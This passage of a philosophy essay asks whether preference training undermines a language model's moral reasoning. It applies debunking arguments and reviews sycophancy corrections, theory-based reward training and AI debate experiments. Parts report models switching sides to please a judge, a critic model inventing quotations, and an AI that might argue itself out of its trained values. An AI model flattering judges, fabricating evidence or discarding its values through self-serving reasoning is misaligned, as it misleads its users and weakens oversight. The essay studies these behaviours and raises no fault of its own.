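Philosophers disagree most about the fourth condition. Street's objection about contaminated tools of reflection implies that realists have no such starting point. Kahane's example of pain shows how much people would lose if they had to give up every premise that evolution helped to explain. Defenders of moral knowledge reply that the same demand would undermine perception and mathematics, because nobody can show that these are reliable without trusting some of their results. If that reply succeeds, people may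 start from the conviction that suffering is bad. But a parent may then also start from the conviction that their own child comes first, and a defender of universal benevolence would need to argue against that conviction without relying on its evolutionary origin.

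## Does preference training debunk a model's own moral reasoning?

Preference training gives people some reason to discount a model's moral reasoning, though much more for some conclusions than for others. The reason takes the form of a debunking argument. Nobody seems to have published that argument about language models in full, so this is a reconstruction:

1. Preference training strongly influenced how the model argues about ethics.
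2. It rewarded the approval of judges, who sometimes prefer an unsound argument to a sound one.
3. Nothing independent of the training shows that the resulting reasoning leads to moral truth.
4. Therefore, when the model reaches a moral conclusion by reasoning, its having done so gives the conclusion little support.

The argument does not imply that the model's conclusions are false, and it doesn't require a model to have beliefs. Suppose a model tells a parent that reading their teenager's diary is fine and gives three reasons. Step 4 concerns how much the parent learns from the model having reached that conclusion. The parent can still evaluate the three reasons themselves.

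Several authors come close to this argument. Kasat and colleagues suggest that alignment training taught models to sound morally mature, but they do not ask whether that leaves the models' conclusions unjustified. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model that earns rewards for moral arguments it judges to be good, and warns that such training might select for how arguments sound. Dale and Saad applied evolutionary debunking to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on the right values. They ask whether human values are a suitable target for AI and how an AI might react to debunking arguments, but they do not say that RLHF undermines a model's own moral reasoning.

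### Why a capacity's purpose matters

The debunking argument assumes that we should doubt whether a capacity rewarded for one task is reliable at another. Koon (2021), in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, defends this assumption by pointing out that things shaped for one task usually fail at most others. The heart, for example, pumps blood well but can't do arithmetic. Koon extends the principle from evolved traits to scientific instruments and other artefacts, so it can also apply to a trained model.

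In one of Koon's examples, a physicist gives Pete a black box that supposedly detects "morphic resonance fields", which Pete has never heard of. The box clicks now and then. Pete phones the manufacturer and learns that the company built the box as a metronome and discarded it because it couldn't keep time. Pete should stop trusting the clicks, although he still doesn't know what a morphic resonance field is.

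Koon uses this case against the philosopher Katia Vavova, who argues that we cannot tell whether our moral judgments are unreliable without assuming something about what morality is like. If Koon is right, someone could doubt a model's moral reasoning because of how it was trained, without first deciding whether parents may read diaries.

But a model's moral reasoning is not much like Pete's box, because we know something about how approval is related to soundness. Koon allows for this kind of knowledge. Someone who knows only that bark protects trees should not expect a piece of it to cure a headache. If they learn that the piece came from a willow, which contains the compound chemists derived aspirin from, the bark's protective purpose is no longer a reason to doubt that it will help. Similarly, training for approval is less worrying because judges read the arguments and often notice bad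 ones.

Koon's rule is that a capacity in doubt can't be used to establish its own reliability, so such reassurance must not come from the model. But unlike evolution, preference training casts doubt only on the model's moral judgment, so a person can still use their own to provide it.

Koon describes a capacity, reading, that passes an outside check. Writing is too recent for evolution to have selected people for their ability to read, but anyone can test that ability by writing a note, asking a friend to read it aloud and comparing the words. A philosopher can check a model's moral arguments in a similar way, but this check is weaker because training rewarded the model for satisfying human readers. The philosopher is therefore more likely than usual to miss a mistake that most raters missed.

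Premise 3 also supports the debunking argument less than it seems to. On Koon's view, a belief loses its justification when the independent evidence suggests, on balance, that its source is unreliable. A lack of independent confirmation is not enough, since even the senses lack it. The debunker therefore needs positive evidence against the model's reasoning, and most of it has to come from premise 2. There is some evidence of this kind. Preference training has made wrong answers more convincing in experiments with an answer key, though these did not involve moral questions. One-sided rewards have also led small models to twist the principles in their constitutions, but no developer would choose those rewards for a product.

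### Judges can follow an argument

Natural selection favoured judgments that caused useful behaviour, whatever the reasons behind them. Preference training can respond to the reasons themselves, because its judges read the arguments they rate. If a rater marks down the diary argument for its false premise, the reward reflects a real fault in the argument.

Rewards and punishments can teach morality even when they look unrelated to it. Kumar and May (2019), in *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs*, imagine a parent who punishes a child for making the parent angry. If the parent gets angry about lying, stealing and unfairness, the child learns something about right and wrong. A parent who mostly got angry about noise would teach the child to be quiet. Likewise, what a model learns from approval depends on what the judges approve of and why.

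The reason-based reply relies on reasoning to correct distorted instincts, but preference training rewards moral arguments directly, so the judges' choices also shaped the reasoning that is supposed to do the correcting. Mercier and Sperber's theory that human reasoning evolved for persuasion raises the same worry about people. But the listeners in their theory had something to lose by accepting a bad argument, whereas a contractor who falls for the diary argument loses nothing.

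A defender of the model can give a version of the reason-based reply too. Developers also train models on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. This training might develop a general ability to reason that carries over to ethics, much as de Lazari-Radek and Singer think human reason does.

*Language Model Moral Competence*, by the research group MINT Lab, gives some grounds for doubting that skill at reasoning about science and mathematics carries over to moral questions. On MoReBench, a collection of moral dilemmas with rubrics written by philosophers, models met an average of 41.5% of the criteria for logical reasoning and 77.5% of those for avoiding harm. Scores on science and mathematics benchmarks did not predict how well a model would do. MINT Lab concludes that models have learned to give inoffensive answers without the reasoning that would support them.

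The scores don't fully support that conclusion. Zhu and Lazar showed that rewriting the benchmark's criteria raised models' results considerably, so the low logic score may partly reflect how strict the criteria were. The scores also can't show that preference training caused the weakness. They do suggest that a model's skill at checkable problems is not enough evidence that its moral reasoning is sound.

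### Is the influence both distorting and large?

Kumar and May think that sweeping debunking arguments tend to fail because it is hard to identify a process that is both defective and the main basis of a large class of moral beliefs. They call this difficulty the debunker's dilemma.

The order in which people read two cases, for example, is irrelevant to what is right. But Kumar and May cite an analysis of studies that found order effects, and about 80% of people's moral intuitions in those studies stayed the same. Incidental disgust, such as at a bad smell in the room, is an equally poor basis for moral judgment, and its effect is so small that it disappears after correcting for unpublished studies. Evolution, by contrast, has influenced people's moral beliefs a great deal, but partly by making them care about fairness, harm and loyalty, and Kumar and May see no reason to call those concerns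 defective.

The same dilemma arises for preference training. If we describe the process as rewarding what judges approve of, it may have a large influence on a model's moral verdicts, but judges often approve of an argument because it is good. Rewarding answers that flatter the user is clearly a defective process, but it may explain only a minority of those verdicts.

The earlier formula for idealised reinforcement shows when the influence would be large. Suppose judges' preferences give one verdict a one-point lead in reward, and β = 1. A model that gave the verdict half the time before training would give it 73% of the time afterwards. If training never made the model abandon the verdict, it would account for 23 of those 73 percentage points, or about a third. A model that already gave the verdict 99% of the time would give it 99.6% of the time after training, so training would explain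 almost none of those answers. With a four-point lead, a verdict the model originally gave 10% of the time would rise to 86%, and training would explain nearly nine in ten of the answers giving that verdict.

Preference training is therefore the main basis of a verdict only where it overturned what the model would otherwise have said. That is probably uncommon for ordinary moral questions, since Alizadeh and colleagues recovered most everyday moral verdicts from models that had never had preference training. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews other research suggesting that models form moral concepts just from training on large amounts of text.

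Premise 1, however, is about how a model argues, and preference training may have changed that more than it changed the model's verdicts. Some researchers now deliberately use such training to shape moral reasoning. *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* describes training in which a small judging model scores answers against the MoReBench rubrics and the scores serve as the reward. A model trained this way would clearly satisfy premise 1, but it might escape the second half of the dilemma because the judge applies standards that philosophers wrote.

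Researchers are at least better placed to measure the influence of preference training than evolutionary debunkers are to measure that of natural selection. According to Isserow's *Evolutionary Hypotheses and Moral Skepticism*, a debunking argument is only as strong as the evidence for its causal story. A developer can train two copies of a model, leave preference training out of one and compare their arguments, whereas nobody can rerun human evolution without selection for cooperation. For the leading assistants, only the developers have the records and computing power to do this, so outsiders still have to guess.

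A defender of the model needs to do more than point out that nobody has proved premise 1. In *Why Undermining Evolutionary Debunkers is not Enough*, del Rio (2021) argues that the same reply fails in the human case. Undermining the evidence for a premise justifies only moderate doubt about it, and we should not doubt the conclusion of a valid argument more than we doubt that its premises are all true. If someone thinks there is a 50% chance that all the premises of the argument about models are true, they should think it at least 50% likely that the model's reasoning gives little support to its conclusions, which is too much doubt to rely on that reasoning alone.

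### Would different training have produced different arguments?

In a later paper, Koon gave a second argument for the debunking conclusion, based on chance rather than purpose. It can be illustrated with a roulette wheel on which each pocket stands for a different set of beliefs about some subject, and the sets largely contradict one another. Most of the sets must contain many false beliefs, so someone who adopts one by spinning the wheel will probably be wrong about a lot. We can know this without knowing anything about the subject.

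Koon thinks the evolution of morality was similarly sensitive to small differences. Chimpanzees and bonobos share 99.6% of their genes, but chimpanzees are far more violent. A leading explanation is that chimpanzees had to compete with gorillas for food on the north bank of the Congo, while bonobos evolved on the south bank, where there were no gorillas. Koon reasons that if the location of a few thousand gorillas can affect how violent a species becomes, slightly different conditions could have given humans very different moral instincts.

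If n equally likely training runs of a model would produce n incompatible verdicts on the same question, each verdict has at most a 1/n chance of being right. The choice of raters, the instructions they receive and the wording of a constitution could all act like the gorillas. In Howe and Carroll's experiment, two copies of the same Llama model argued for caution or for risk, depending on which their training had rewarded.

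Evidence is mixed on whether ordinary models agree about morality. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) compared models from most major developers using Haidt's theory that moral judgments draw on basic concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty. The models differed from one another and from people in which concerns they relied on, and the differences were greater among more capable models. But *Agreement Is Not Alignment* found that three leading models chose the same principles more often than two people did. This agreement is not strong evidence that the models are right, because all three developers may have rewarded similar preferences.

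Koon makes an exception for instincts that evolution would have favoured in almost any conditions, such as treating one's own pain as bad. Some of a model's moral verdicts are probably just as stable. It is hard to imagine a developer's raters rewarding arguments for torturing children, so the roulette comparison doesn't apply to a model's view on that, though it applies much better to its view on diaries.

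### Does the argument prove too much?

People also learn how to argue by seeing which arguments others approve of. Teachers give better marks to essays they find convincing, and editors publish articles they like. The raters learned to judge arguments this way too. If learning from approval debunks a model's moral reasoning, it seems to debunk every educated person's too.

One possible answer is that developers control models more completely than parents control children. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, compares training a model with raising a child. It also acknowledges that Anthropic has much more influence over Claude than a parent has over a child, and that the company has a commercial incentive that might affect which traits it brings out. Parents don't usually have a financial incentive to make their children's arguments appealing to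 strangers.

More influence doesn't necessarily mean more distortion, however. A strict tutor who notices every fallacy may influence a student more than a lazy one does, and the student reasons better for it. The distortion depends on how often the arguments the judge approves are sound, and whether anything else can correct the judge's mistakes. Most people can also be corrected by the results of their decisions and by objections from people they have treated badly. A model that advises a parent about a teenager's diary normally gets no feedback from the teenager, or from the parent a year later. But it has also learned from millions of pages by people who disagreed with one another and were not trying to please its raters.

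The argument therefore applies to people too, but to different degrees. Someone who learned to argue by winning applause at a debating club has more reason to worry than someone whose teachers looked for mistakes. Applying to people would be a problem for the argument only if it supported complete distrust, since almost everyone would then have to give up their moral views. It supports distrust only in degrees, so it can apply to everyone without that absurd result.

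If evolutionary debunking succeeds against people, the problem for models is worse, because even judges who never fell for a fallacy would reward arguments from premises that evolution had led them to accept, and the model would learn to argue from those premises. But this would be no reason to single out the model, since its judges' moral views would be no better founded.

### Which conclusions are most exposed?

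A local version of the argument, which challenges only a few kinds of conclusion, is more convincing than a global one because accepting it would require revising far fewer beliefs. Dale and Saad suggest that when an argument challenges a very large part of what someone believes, it may be more reasonable to reject the argument than to rebuild the beliefs.

Conclusions that judges already liked are the most exposed, because a model would probably have argued for them whether or not the case was good. A simple calculation illustrates this. Suppose a good case for some conclusion is as likely to exist as not. If judges like the conclusion, the model might argue for it 90% of the time when there is a good case and 75% of the time when there isn't. The chance that there is a good case, given that the model argued for one, is

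0.90 / (0.90 + 0.75) ≈ 55%.

If judges dislike the conclusion, the model might argue for it 30% of the time when there is a good case and 5% of the time when there isn't. The chance is then

0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05) ≈ 86%.

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. A worried parent learns little from a model that says their worry justifies reading the diary, and more from one that tells them to put it back. De Lazari-Radek and Singer reason similarly when they trust the principle of universal benevolence on the grounds that evolution would not have favoured it.

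This test is easy to misapply. Raters may like a model that disagrees politely with users, in which case they would favour telling the parent to put the diary back. A conclusion that nobody likes can also be wrong, and raters like many true conclusions. For example, a model's argument against torture is weak evidence because everyone dislikes torture, but people have plenty of other grounds for thinking torture is wrong.

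Kumar and May propose an even more selective kind of debunking, which compares two similar cases:

1. Some difference between the cases is the main reason why a person judges them differently.
2. The difference is morally irrelevant.
3. Therefore, the person is unjustified in holding at least one of the two judgments.

They illustrate this with a study of parole decisions, in which judges granted parole to about 65% of applicants just after a meal and to almost none just before one. Hunger has no bearing on who deserves parole, so it follows only that judges should treat similar applicants alike before and after meals. The finding doesn't establish that hungry judges are too harsh, because judges who have just eaten might be too lenient.

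This form suits language models because researchers can change one detail of a question and ask it again repeatedly. *VAL-Bench* (2025) tests whether a model endorses a position in one response and denies it in another. It treats a model that does both as having no working set of values to align with. The user's identity may be one irrelevant difference. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* cites Simmons's 2022 finding that models adapt their moral justifications to the user's apparent identity.

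One test of this kind, suggested earlier, is to give a model the same diary dispute from the parent's side and then from the teenager's. This test doesn't require a theory of moral truth. Kumar and May warn that it matters how researchers describe the difference between two cases. For example, a policy that helps black applicants but not white ones may seem to distinguish people by skin colour, when the relevant difference is a history of mistreatment.

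However, consistent moral reasoning can still be unsound. *Consistency Is Not Validity* reports that rewarding a model's moral arguments by its own standards made it "decisive but pliable", in the words of the paper's full title. Selective debunking can expose some of the distortions from training, but it would miss a model that took the parent's side no matter who was asking.

### If moral truth depends on attitudes

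The debunking argument has so far assumed that people can approve of moral claims that are false. How easily this can happen depends on what moral truth is. For a realist, no amount of approval makes a moral premise true, so the debunking argument applies in full.

Street's alternative to realism is constructivism, which Dale and Saad summarize as the view that the moral facts are whatever a certain procedure would construct from people's actual moral attitudes. In a simple version, the procedure is reflection with full information. On this view, raters' approval is evidence about the attitudes that the moral facts depend on, so training a model on that approval gives it some evidence about those facts.

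That does not make the raters' verdicts correct. They usually judge within minutes, without full information, and their attitudes may not be the relevant ones. If the right answer about the diary depends on what this family would accept after careful reflection, a few dozen contractors' first impressions are a poor substitute. Dale and Saad describe someone who believes that wasting food is always wrong, but would abandon the belief after reflecting with full information about its evolutionary origin. For a constructivist, learning about that origin is direct evidence that the belief is false. Similarly, if raters liked the diary argument only because they overlooked its false premise, their approval wouldn't survive fully informed reflection.

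Another version would construct moral truth for a model from the model's own attitudes, if it has any. Training could then hardly give the model false moral beliefs, because it would have created the standard for their truth. Koon compares a view like this to a roulette wheel on which each pocket carries the belief that the ball landed there. Every spin produces a true belief, but Koon calls the corresponding view of human morality a form of biological relativism. A parent could also ignore the model's verdict, because it would be true only by the model's standard.

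Expressivists hold that moral claims mainly express attitudes and do not describe facts. If they are right, there may be no moral fact for a model's reasoning to miss, and premise 3 needs rewriting. One could ask instead whether the attitude behind a verdict is informed and consistent, and whose attitude it is. If a model has no attitudes of its own, its condemnation of snooping might express nothing, or it might repeat an attitude of the people who trained it.

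Many expressivists also want to say that people can be mistaken about morality and that slavery's defenders were. Dale and Saad point out that the more of this ordinary talk expressivists keep, the more they have to explain why it doesn't expose their view to debunking arguments again. Kumar and May make a similar point about any plausible theory, including relativist ones, because all of them allow that moral beliefs can be mistaken or groundless.

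Choosing a convenient theory of morality is not enough to answer the debunking argument. Dale and Saad note that realism could be inconvenient for AI alignment and still be true. They add that constructivism is also a claim about what morality is like, and that people might believe it for reasons unrelated to its truth. Koon replies that researchers know far too little about where constructivists' beliefs come from to debunk them. With a language model, researchers could at least find out whether training rewarded one theory over another.

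A bad moral inference is bad under any theory of moral truth. If "responsible people gather information" doesn't imply that this parent may read this diary, then realists, constructivists and expressivists should all reject the inference.

### A model as judge in its own case

Models can read about how developers train them, so a model might encounter this argument and try to assess it. Dale and Saad expect that an AI able to respond to debunking arguments might question any attempt to give it human values, because evolution shaped the people who helped choose those values. It might also object that people often influence others in ways that have little to do with truth. Dale and Saad compare such an AI to people who come to distrust their religious or political upbringing.

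A model can't rule out that training has distorted its moral reasoning by going over its reasons for several verdicts and finding them sound, because training may also have distorted how it judges those reasons. Koon describes a similar mistake. Alex learns that a colleague put a drug in his coffee that makes half of those who take it hallucinate geese. On the way home he sees three geese in a field and concludes that he can't be hallucinating, because he can see that the geese are really there. Koon adds that it wouldn't help if the geese looked utterly convincing to Alex. Similarly, it wouldn't help if a model were very confident that its arguments are good.

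A "yes" from the model is no more reliable than a "no". Judges may like modest answers, so training could have taught the model to admit faults, just as it could have taught it to deny them.

A cleverer model might object that the debunking argument undermines itself. The argument depends on a principle about when beliefs are justified, and the model applies that principle with the same trained reasoning it uses for moral questions. If training has undermined that reasoning, the objection goes, it has also undermined the argument, so the model can keep its moral conclusions.

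Koon answers this in a later paper with the example of Eric, who has just formed several new moral opinions when he learns that he has taken a drug that distorts all reasoning about what one ought to do or believe. He decides to suspend judgment about those opinions. The drug has also affected that decision, so he can't fully trust it either. But Koon points out that the second doubt doesn't cancel the first. Someone who can trust neither their moral opinions nor their reasoning about what to do next has even more reason to be cautious.

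Eric does have one advantage, because Koon stipulates that the drug leaves him able to read the label on the bottle. A model may have a similar advantage. If it learned mathematics from checked answers, it can work out how a given reward would change the mix of its arguments, and it can read a report of who the raters were. That would help it assess premise 1. But to determine how often the raters approved of unsound moral arguments, it would need the same moral judgment that is in doubt.

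Dale and Saad doubt that RLHF would teach a model to respond well to debunking arguments. They note that people receive feedback from others all their lives, and that it would still be foolhardy to let a high-stakes decision depend on how an ordinary adult responds to such an argument. Raters would have to give feedback on debunking arguments in particular, and experts disagree about the right responses. Hiding the arguments from a model would probably not work either, because a capable model could rediscover them or take the gap in its knowledge as a sign that they were good.

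They would rather a model changed its values too little in response to such arguments than too much, because a model that wrongly keeps its values can be corrected later, while one that wrongly abandons them might do great harm first. For this reason, they suggest using RLHF to train models to ask a human overseer before any high-stakes action. They also propose a parliament of AIs with different outlooks, such as a utilitarian, a defender of duties and a believer in common sense, which could act only when most or all of its members agreed. An argument that misled one member might not mislead the others, but if they had all gone through similar preference training, it might mislead them all.

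Anthropic's constitution raises the self-assessment problem in practice. Anthropic hopes that Claude will endorse the document's values on careful reflection. It says it wants this both for Claude's own good and because values imposed from outside may crack under pressure or be "rationalized away". It also asks Claude models for feedback, and several commented on drafts and often wrote first versions of the text.

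Neither reason requires the model's endorsement to be evidence that the values are correct. It would be weak evidence, because Anthropic trains the model on documents like the one it is endorsing. Disagreement would be more informative, because an objection that the training had not encouraged would be harder to attribute to that training. Anthropic says it wants to know if Claude comes to disagree after genuine reflection.

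## Can a moral argument be trusted on its merits, whatever training produced it?

A parent who asks a model about the diary can check its argument without deciding whether the model is a good judge of morality, because whether an argument is sound doesn't depend on who produced it. In the same way, a customer can add up a bill and find the total correct even if the salesman earns more by overcharging.

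The conclusion of the debunking argument was only that a model's reaching a verdict is little reason to believe it. A defender of this reply can accept that, because the support now comes from the model's argument for the verdict. Even proof that preference training had rewarded flattery would not change whether each premise of that argument is true.

### Following an argument or trusting its source

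Suppose two parents receive the diary argument from earlier. One skims it, finds it sensible and opens the diary. That parent is relying on the model, so the model's training matters a great deal. The other relies on their own judgment, spots the false premise and rejects the argument.

A rough way to tell trust in the model from trust in its argument is to imagine that the model chose its verdict by tossing a coin and then wrote the best case it could. A reader who had accepted the verdict on the model's word should then drop it, but one who had properly checked the argument would have much less reason to.

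Most readers fall somewhere in between. For example, a parent can see how a conclusion depends on research about teenage safety but will probably take the research on trust.

A moral argument can also mislead by leaving things out. New facts don't invalidate a valid mathematical proof, but moral arguments usually weigh one consideration against another, so a new consideration can change the answer. "The diary might reveal a danger, so you have a reason to read it" may be sound, but it doesn't follow that the parent should read it, because the teenager's trust may matter more. Even a parent who checks every sentence of the reply is relying on the model not to have left out something important.

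### When passing a check means less

Readers also make mistakes when they do check. Suppose that arguments for true moral claims pass a reader's check 90% of the time, and arguments for false ones pass 20% of the time. If a claim was as likely to be true as false beforehand, a pass raises its probability to

0.90 / (0.90 + 0.20) ≈ 82%.

Now suppose that training has made the model much better at arguing for false claims, so that 70% of those arguments pass. A pass then raises the probability only to

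0.90 / (0.90 + 0.70) ≈ 56%.

The reader is just as careful in both cases, but a pass is weaker evidence that the claim is true in the second because the model has been optimised to get one. A failure is still informative. If an argument fails the check after this training, the chance that its claim is false is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10), or 75%.

These numbers are invented, but Wen and colleagues did find, in a flawed reading experiment, a large rise in how often people accepted wrong answers.

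A reader who has understood a sound argument has more than a "pass", because they can see for themselves why the conclusion is true. But a reader who has missed a false premise also feels that they have understood the argument. Preference training makes this impression of soundness a poorer guide to which arguments are sound, although it does not make a sound argument any less sound.

The loss depends on how many mistakes the check lets through. A working proof checker accepts no invalid proofs, so a model cannot learn to get one past it, and nobody needs to know how the model was trained. The chance that a claim is true before the check also matters. If 90% of the moral claims a model argues for are true, a claim whose argument passes has a 92% chance of being true even after the training in the example, but the check has added only two percentage points.

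### Why are moral premises harder to check than inferences?

To check an inference, a reader can look for a case in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. One such case refutes the inference, and finding one doesn't require special moral knowledge.

However, anyone can repair a bad inference by adding a stronger premise. The diary argument could begin with the claim that parents should read anything that might bear on their children's safety. The diary might bear on the child's safety, so the parent should read it. This argument is valid, and the only doubtful part is its first premise.

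A reader can test that premise on other cases. It seems to require parents to read their adult children's medical records too, and a parent who finds that absurd should reject it. But this test relies on a second moral judgment, and someone could avoid the objection by limiting the premise to teenagers. At some point the reader has to ask whether the premise seems right. Raters answer a very similar question during preference training, so the training would have favoured premises that seem right to most people.

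In an experiment by Google DeepMind researchers, formal logic could show that two duties conflicted, but not which one should give way. *Consistency Is Not Validity* describes how they used a language model to extract dilemmas from four classic novels and write each one in logical form, as a situation and two duties. A solver, a program that tests whether a set of statements can all be true together, then confirmed for 156 of 185 dilemmas that a person could fulfil either duty but not both. A judging model decided questions such as whether preventing serious harm outweighs keeping a promise, and no formal check constrained its answers.

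Readers can at least avoid judging an argument by its presentation. In *Faithful or Fabricated*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) gave AI judges the same pairs of summaries under different labels, some of them false. The labels, greater length and a confident tone all changed the judges' choices and explanations. The judges became much less sensitive to labels when they had to write down their evidence first and then score the summaries from those notes alone.

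A parent could do something similar by deciding whether they accept each premise before reading the model's conclusion. A welcome conclusion would then be less likely to sway them, but any mistaken moral views they already held would still affect which premises they accept.

### Removing the reward for agreement

Developers could also change what they reward. Shapira and colleagues derive a correction for sycophancy that subtracts a penalty, λ, from the reward of any answer that endorses a user's false belief:

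corrected reward = r − λA.

Here r is the original reward, and A is 1 if the answer endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it. The penalty is

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀),

or zero if that number is negative. As before, β is the optimization pressure, and m₁ and m₀ are now the average weights of the endorsing and correcting answers. Under the idealised formula for reinforcement, this penalty stops training from making endorsement more common than it was in the base policy. Shapira and colleagues prove that it does so with the smallest possible change to the trained model.

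In the earlier diary example, training raised the model's rate of support from 50% to 70%. A penalty of about 0.85 would keep the rate at 50%. The correction only prevents an increase, so a model that was too agreeable before this training would stay that way.

Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty themselves. They cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and found less sycophancy when they then chose the highest-scoring of several answers. The penalty depends on detecting agreement reliably, which is difficult when an answer endorses a view only through what it emphasises. A model could also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

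The penalty is also harder to use on moral questions, because it applies only when the user's belief is false. Someone would have to decide that the parent is wrong about the diary before using it. Developers could instead apply it to every moral opinion, but then training could no longer make the model agree more often with users who are right.

The penalty also lowers the reward of every endorsing answer by the same amount, so it doesn't change their probabilities relative to one another. A slick defence of reading the diary would still gain just as much over a plain one. In the worked example, the correction could make a model argue less often for false claims that users believe, but the arguments it did give for them would pass a reader's check as easily as before.

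### Arguing from a stated theory

If readers can't easily check a moral premise, a developer could at least set the premises in advance and reward the model for reasoning from them. *MoralReason* (An and Du, 2026) did this with utilitarianism, deontology (the ethics of duty) and virtue ethics, which asks what an action shows about someone's character.

An and Du took 680 dilemmas that had divided human annotators and had Claude Sonnet 4 reason through each one under each theory. They treated the action it chose as the correct answer for that theory. They then trained a separate copy of a small model, Qwen3-4B, for each theory, using 119 dilemmas on which the theories disagreed. The copy earned 3 points for choosing the same action as Claude, lost 1 point for choosing the other action, and lost 3 points if its choice was unclear. It also earned 0.3 points for each of the theory's keywords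 in its reasoning, up to a maximum of 2 points.

An and Du tested the copies on 50 new dilemmas, with no mention of any theory in the prompt. They scored how well each copy's choices fitted the three theories, scaling the scores to add up to 1. (A score of 0.96 therefore does not mean that 96% of the choices matched.)

| Theory rewarded | Score before training | Best score during training |
|---|---|---|
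| Utilitarianism | 0.207 | 0.964 |
| Deontology | 0.207 | 0.657 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.586 | 0.586 |

The training clearly changed which theory the first two copies followed on unfamiliar cases. The results probably overstate the method's effect a little, because An and Du reported each copy's best score on the test dilemmas from any point in training. The deontological copy got worse after its peak, and training for virtue ethics never improved on the starting score.

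One of the dilemmas concerns a wounded enemy soldier who cannot fight now but soon will. The utilitarian label is to kill the soldier, and the deontological label is to refuse. The same method can therefore train a model to give either answer, and its success shows that the model conforms to a theory, not that the theory is true. The model also conforms only to Claude Sonnet 4's reading of the theory, which a proponent of that theory might dispute.

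The reward is also a weak test of reasoning. An and Du set the keyword bonus too low to make up for choosing the wrong action. But an answer with the right action earns 3 points without any keywords and 5 with seven, whether or not the reasoning supports the choice.

Training of this kind could still help a reader. If a model openly argues from utilitarian premises, a parent knows what they would have to accept and can concentrate on whether the conclusion follows. They could also ask for a deontological argument. If the two arguments reach different conclusions about the diary, the parent learns that the answer depends on how much a right to privacy matters compared with the consequences, which training on either theory would not settle.

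### Giving the judge an opponent to listen to

In a debate, one model argues for an answer, another argues against it, and a judge decides. Supporters of this method hope that a lie is easier to refute than to tell convincingly. In the diary example, a second model could speak for the teenager and point out that the argument relies on a false premise and leaves out trust. If it did this reliably, fewer arguments for false claims would pass, which would lower the 70% in the worked example.

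Debate has helped people with factual questions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges' accuracy on claims about COVID-19 rose by 6.9% after a debate but fell by 1.3% after advice from a single AI.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about little-known developments in science and technology. About half the participants started with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, whereas a single adviser, who was equally likely to argue for either statement, made no significant difference. The researchers treat the single adviser as a stand-in for ordinary RLHF, in which the judge also hears only one side. Even with debate, people did only modestly better than chance, though combining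 several people's judgments, with more weight for the more confident ones, raised accuracy to 65.3%.

Among AI judges, debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but reduced that of a small model, Gemma-3-4B, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Panels of seven AI judges also discussed a debate before giving a final answer. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority were more likely to abandon a correct answer than a wrong one, but the reverse was true in panels of different models.

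In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) measured how often a judge accepts a wrong answer, which is the quantity that matters most in the worked example. They used programming and logic problems, with a weaker model judging a stronger one's answers. In three of five pairings, adding a critic reduced the rate of accepting wrong answers by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, while judges rejected correct answers about as often as before. If a critic lowered that rate from 70% to 60% in the worked example, a pass would raise a 50% probability to 60% instead of 56%, which is a small improvement.

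In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarise its criticisms without checking them. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at spotting mistakes and the judge verifies the critic's claims. Neither condition is easy to establish for moral questions, because nobody has an answer key to show whether the critic is better.

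Elasky and colleagues did not train any models on the debates. Kenton and colleagues did, and found that the judge's votes stayed informative for much longer with a critic. Their models' behaviour helps to explain why. Only the model trained without a critic learned to add comments to its solutions as if it were the judge or the critic, and by the later stages of training it did so almost every time.

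The critic quibbled over the wording of problems, and it invented quotations when the researchers weakened the judge. Letting the first model reply made the weakened judge more reliable. Kenton and colleagues warn that value judgments may be harder than mathematics, because a judge has less help telling a sound argument from a merely plausible one.

The few experiments with moral questions can't show whether debate leads judges to the truth. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), four models debated 145 moral dilemmas and other contested questions. The researchers first recorded which side each model consistently favoured. They then let it choose a side to defend before a judge whose description suggested the opposite view. The models often switched to the side the judge would like, but rarely switched when they knew nothing about the judge. So facing an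 opponent does not by itself remove a model's incentive to please the judge.

In the debates, the judge had no assigned opinions, and models won more often when they defended the view they had originally favoured. This is encouraging if a model's original view tends to be the better supported one, but the experiment could not establish whether it does. When another model compared individual arguments, it rated those written against a model's original view as clearer and more relevant than those written for it.

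The judge also picked the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whoever was arguing for it. Carro and colleagues suspect that the judge's own opinions played a large part, though one side might have had the better case.

Some influences on the judge were plainly irrelevant to the merits of the arguments. When the debaters took turns, the one who spoke second had a significant advantage in almost every pairing. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) reports that the format also matters when models debate each other about everyday dilemmas.

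Debate probably helps most when an argument leaves something out, because an opponent has a strong reason to mention it. It helps least when the debaters and the judge all accept the same false premise. Two models could argue about whether this parent has enough evidence of danger without either questioning whether evidence of danger justifies reading a diary.

### Asking again in different words

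Consistency checks, such as the earlier test of telling the diary dispute from both sides, can be run without knowing the right answer. A model that fails one may have given a wrong verdict, or the question may have no single right answer, in which case the model should not have sounded so sure.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, reworded 2,939 everyday dilemmas from the Reddit forum mentioned earlier. They gave the different versions to four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Small edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of the verdicts. That is hardly more than chance variation, since the models disagreed with themselves in 4 to 13% of cases when they simply saw the same text again.

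Changing the narration altered 24.3% of the verdicts. One version told the story in the third person, and another kept the first person but removed the forum's phrasing of the question. A change of narrator can legitimately matter a little, because people describing their own quarrels tend to leave things out. But two reviewers examined 100 of the reworded dilemmas and found the central conflict unchanged in all of them. The verdicts changed most often when the model had blamed nobody.

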